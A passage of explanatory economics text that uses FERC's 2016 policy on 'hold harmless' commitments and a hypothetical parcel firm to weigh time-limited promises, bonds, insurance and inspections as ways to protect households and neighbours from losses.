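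FERC's *Policy Statement* (2016) withdrew the proposal and confirmed that FERC would continue to accept promises with time limits, though it adopted part of its proposal on controls and procedures for tracking the costs. Companies had often relied on a standard sentence saying that customers wouldn't pay for the deal for five years. Akin Gump's *FERC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on “Hold Harmless” Commitments* had said that such short assurances would probably no longer be enough under the proposal. For the parcel firm, a sensible limit would be a year or two after the last payment to the households, with the price per parcel published throughout.

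The firm could instead post a bond, which it gets back only if nobody loses. Virginia similarly requires collateral from large electricity users. The parcel firm could deposit $27,000 with an independent holder, enough to cover the customers' and drivers' largest plausible losses. If it could otherwise earn 5 per cent on that money, the bond would cost it $1,350 a year. To get the deposit back, the firm would have to show that these groups hadn't lost, so an answer of "not shown" would no longer work in its favour.

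A bond fails if it is too small or if the holder returns it before the loss appears. It is also a poor way to cover rare disasters. At the same rate, a $2 million bond against a fire would cost $100,000 a year, while the expected loss is $14,000.

Insurance is cheaper for this purpose because the insurer needs to hold much less than $2 million per depot. A fair premium for full cover is $4,000 a year with inspections and $14,000 without them, so an owner who had to buy it would keep the inspections, as long as the insurer checked that they took place. But the agent could weaken the cover by choosing a large deductible, accepting exclusions for badly maintained equipment or letting the policy lapse.

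Full cover would cost the owner more than the constraint requires. The neighbours already faced a 0.2 per cent risk of a fire in the baseline, and he doesn't owe them compensation for that. If he kept the inspectors and paid the households a lump sum, the $4,000 premium would use up what he had left from the night schedule, even before the insurer's own costs were added. For this depot, promising to continue the inspections and letting the auditor see the reports is cheaper. Insurance makes more sense for a new risk that the firm can't remove, such as keeping more charging batteries in the building overnight.

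These safeguards can also make a worthwhile change unprofitable. The lump-sum alternative leaves the owner only $4,000, and he might abandon the night schedule if the bond, bookkeeping and auditor's fees cost more than that. Each household would then lose the $100 it stood to gain. A city with many such firms could reduce these costs by writing one set of terms for all of them, including a fixed payment, a price linked to other carriers' rates and a schedule of inspections.
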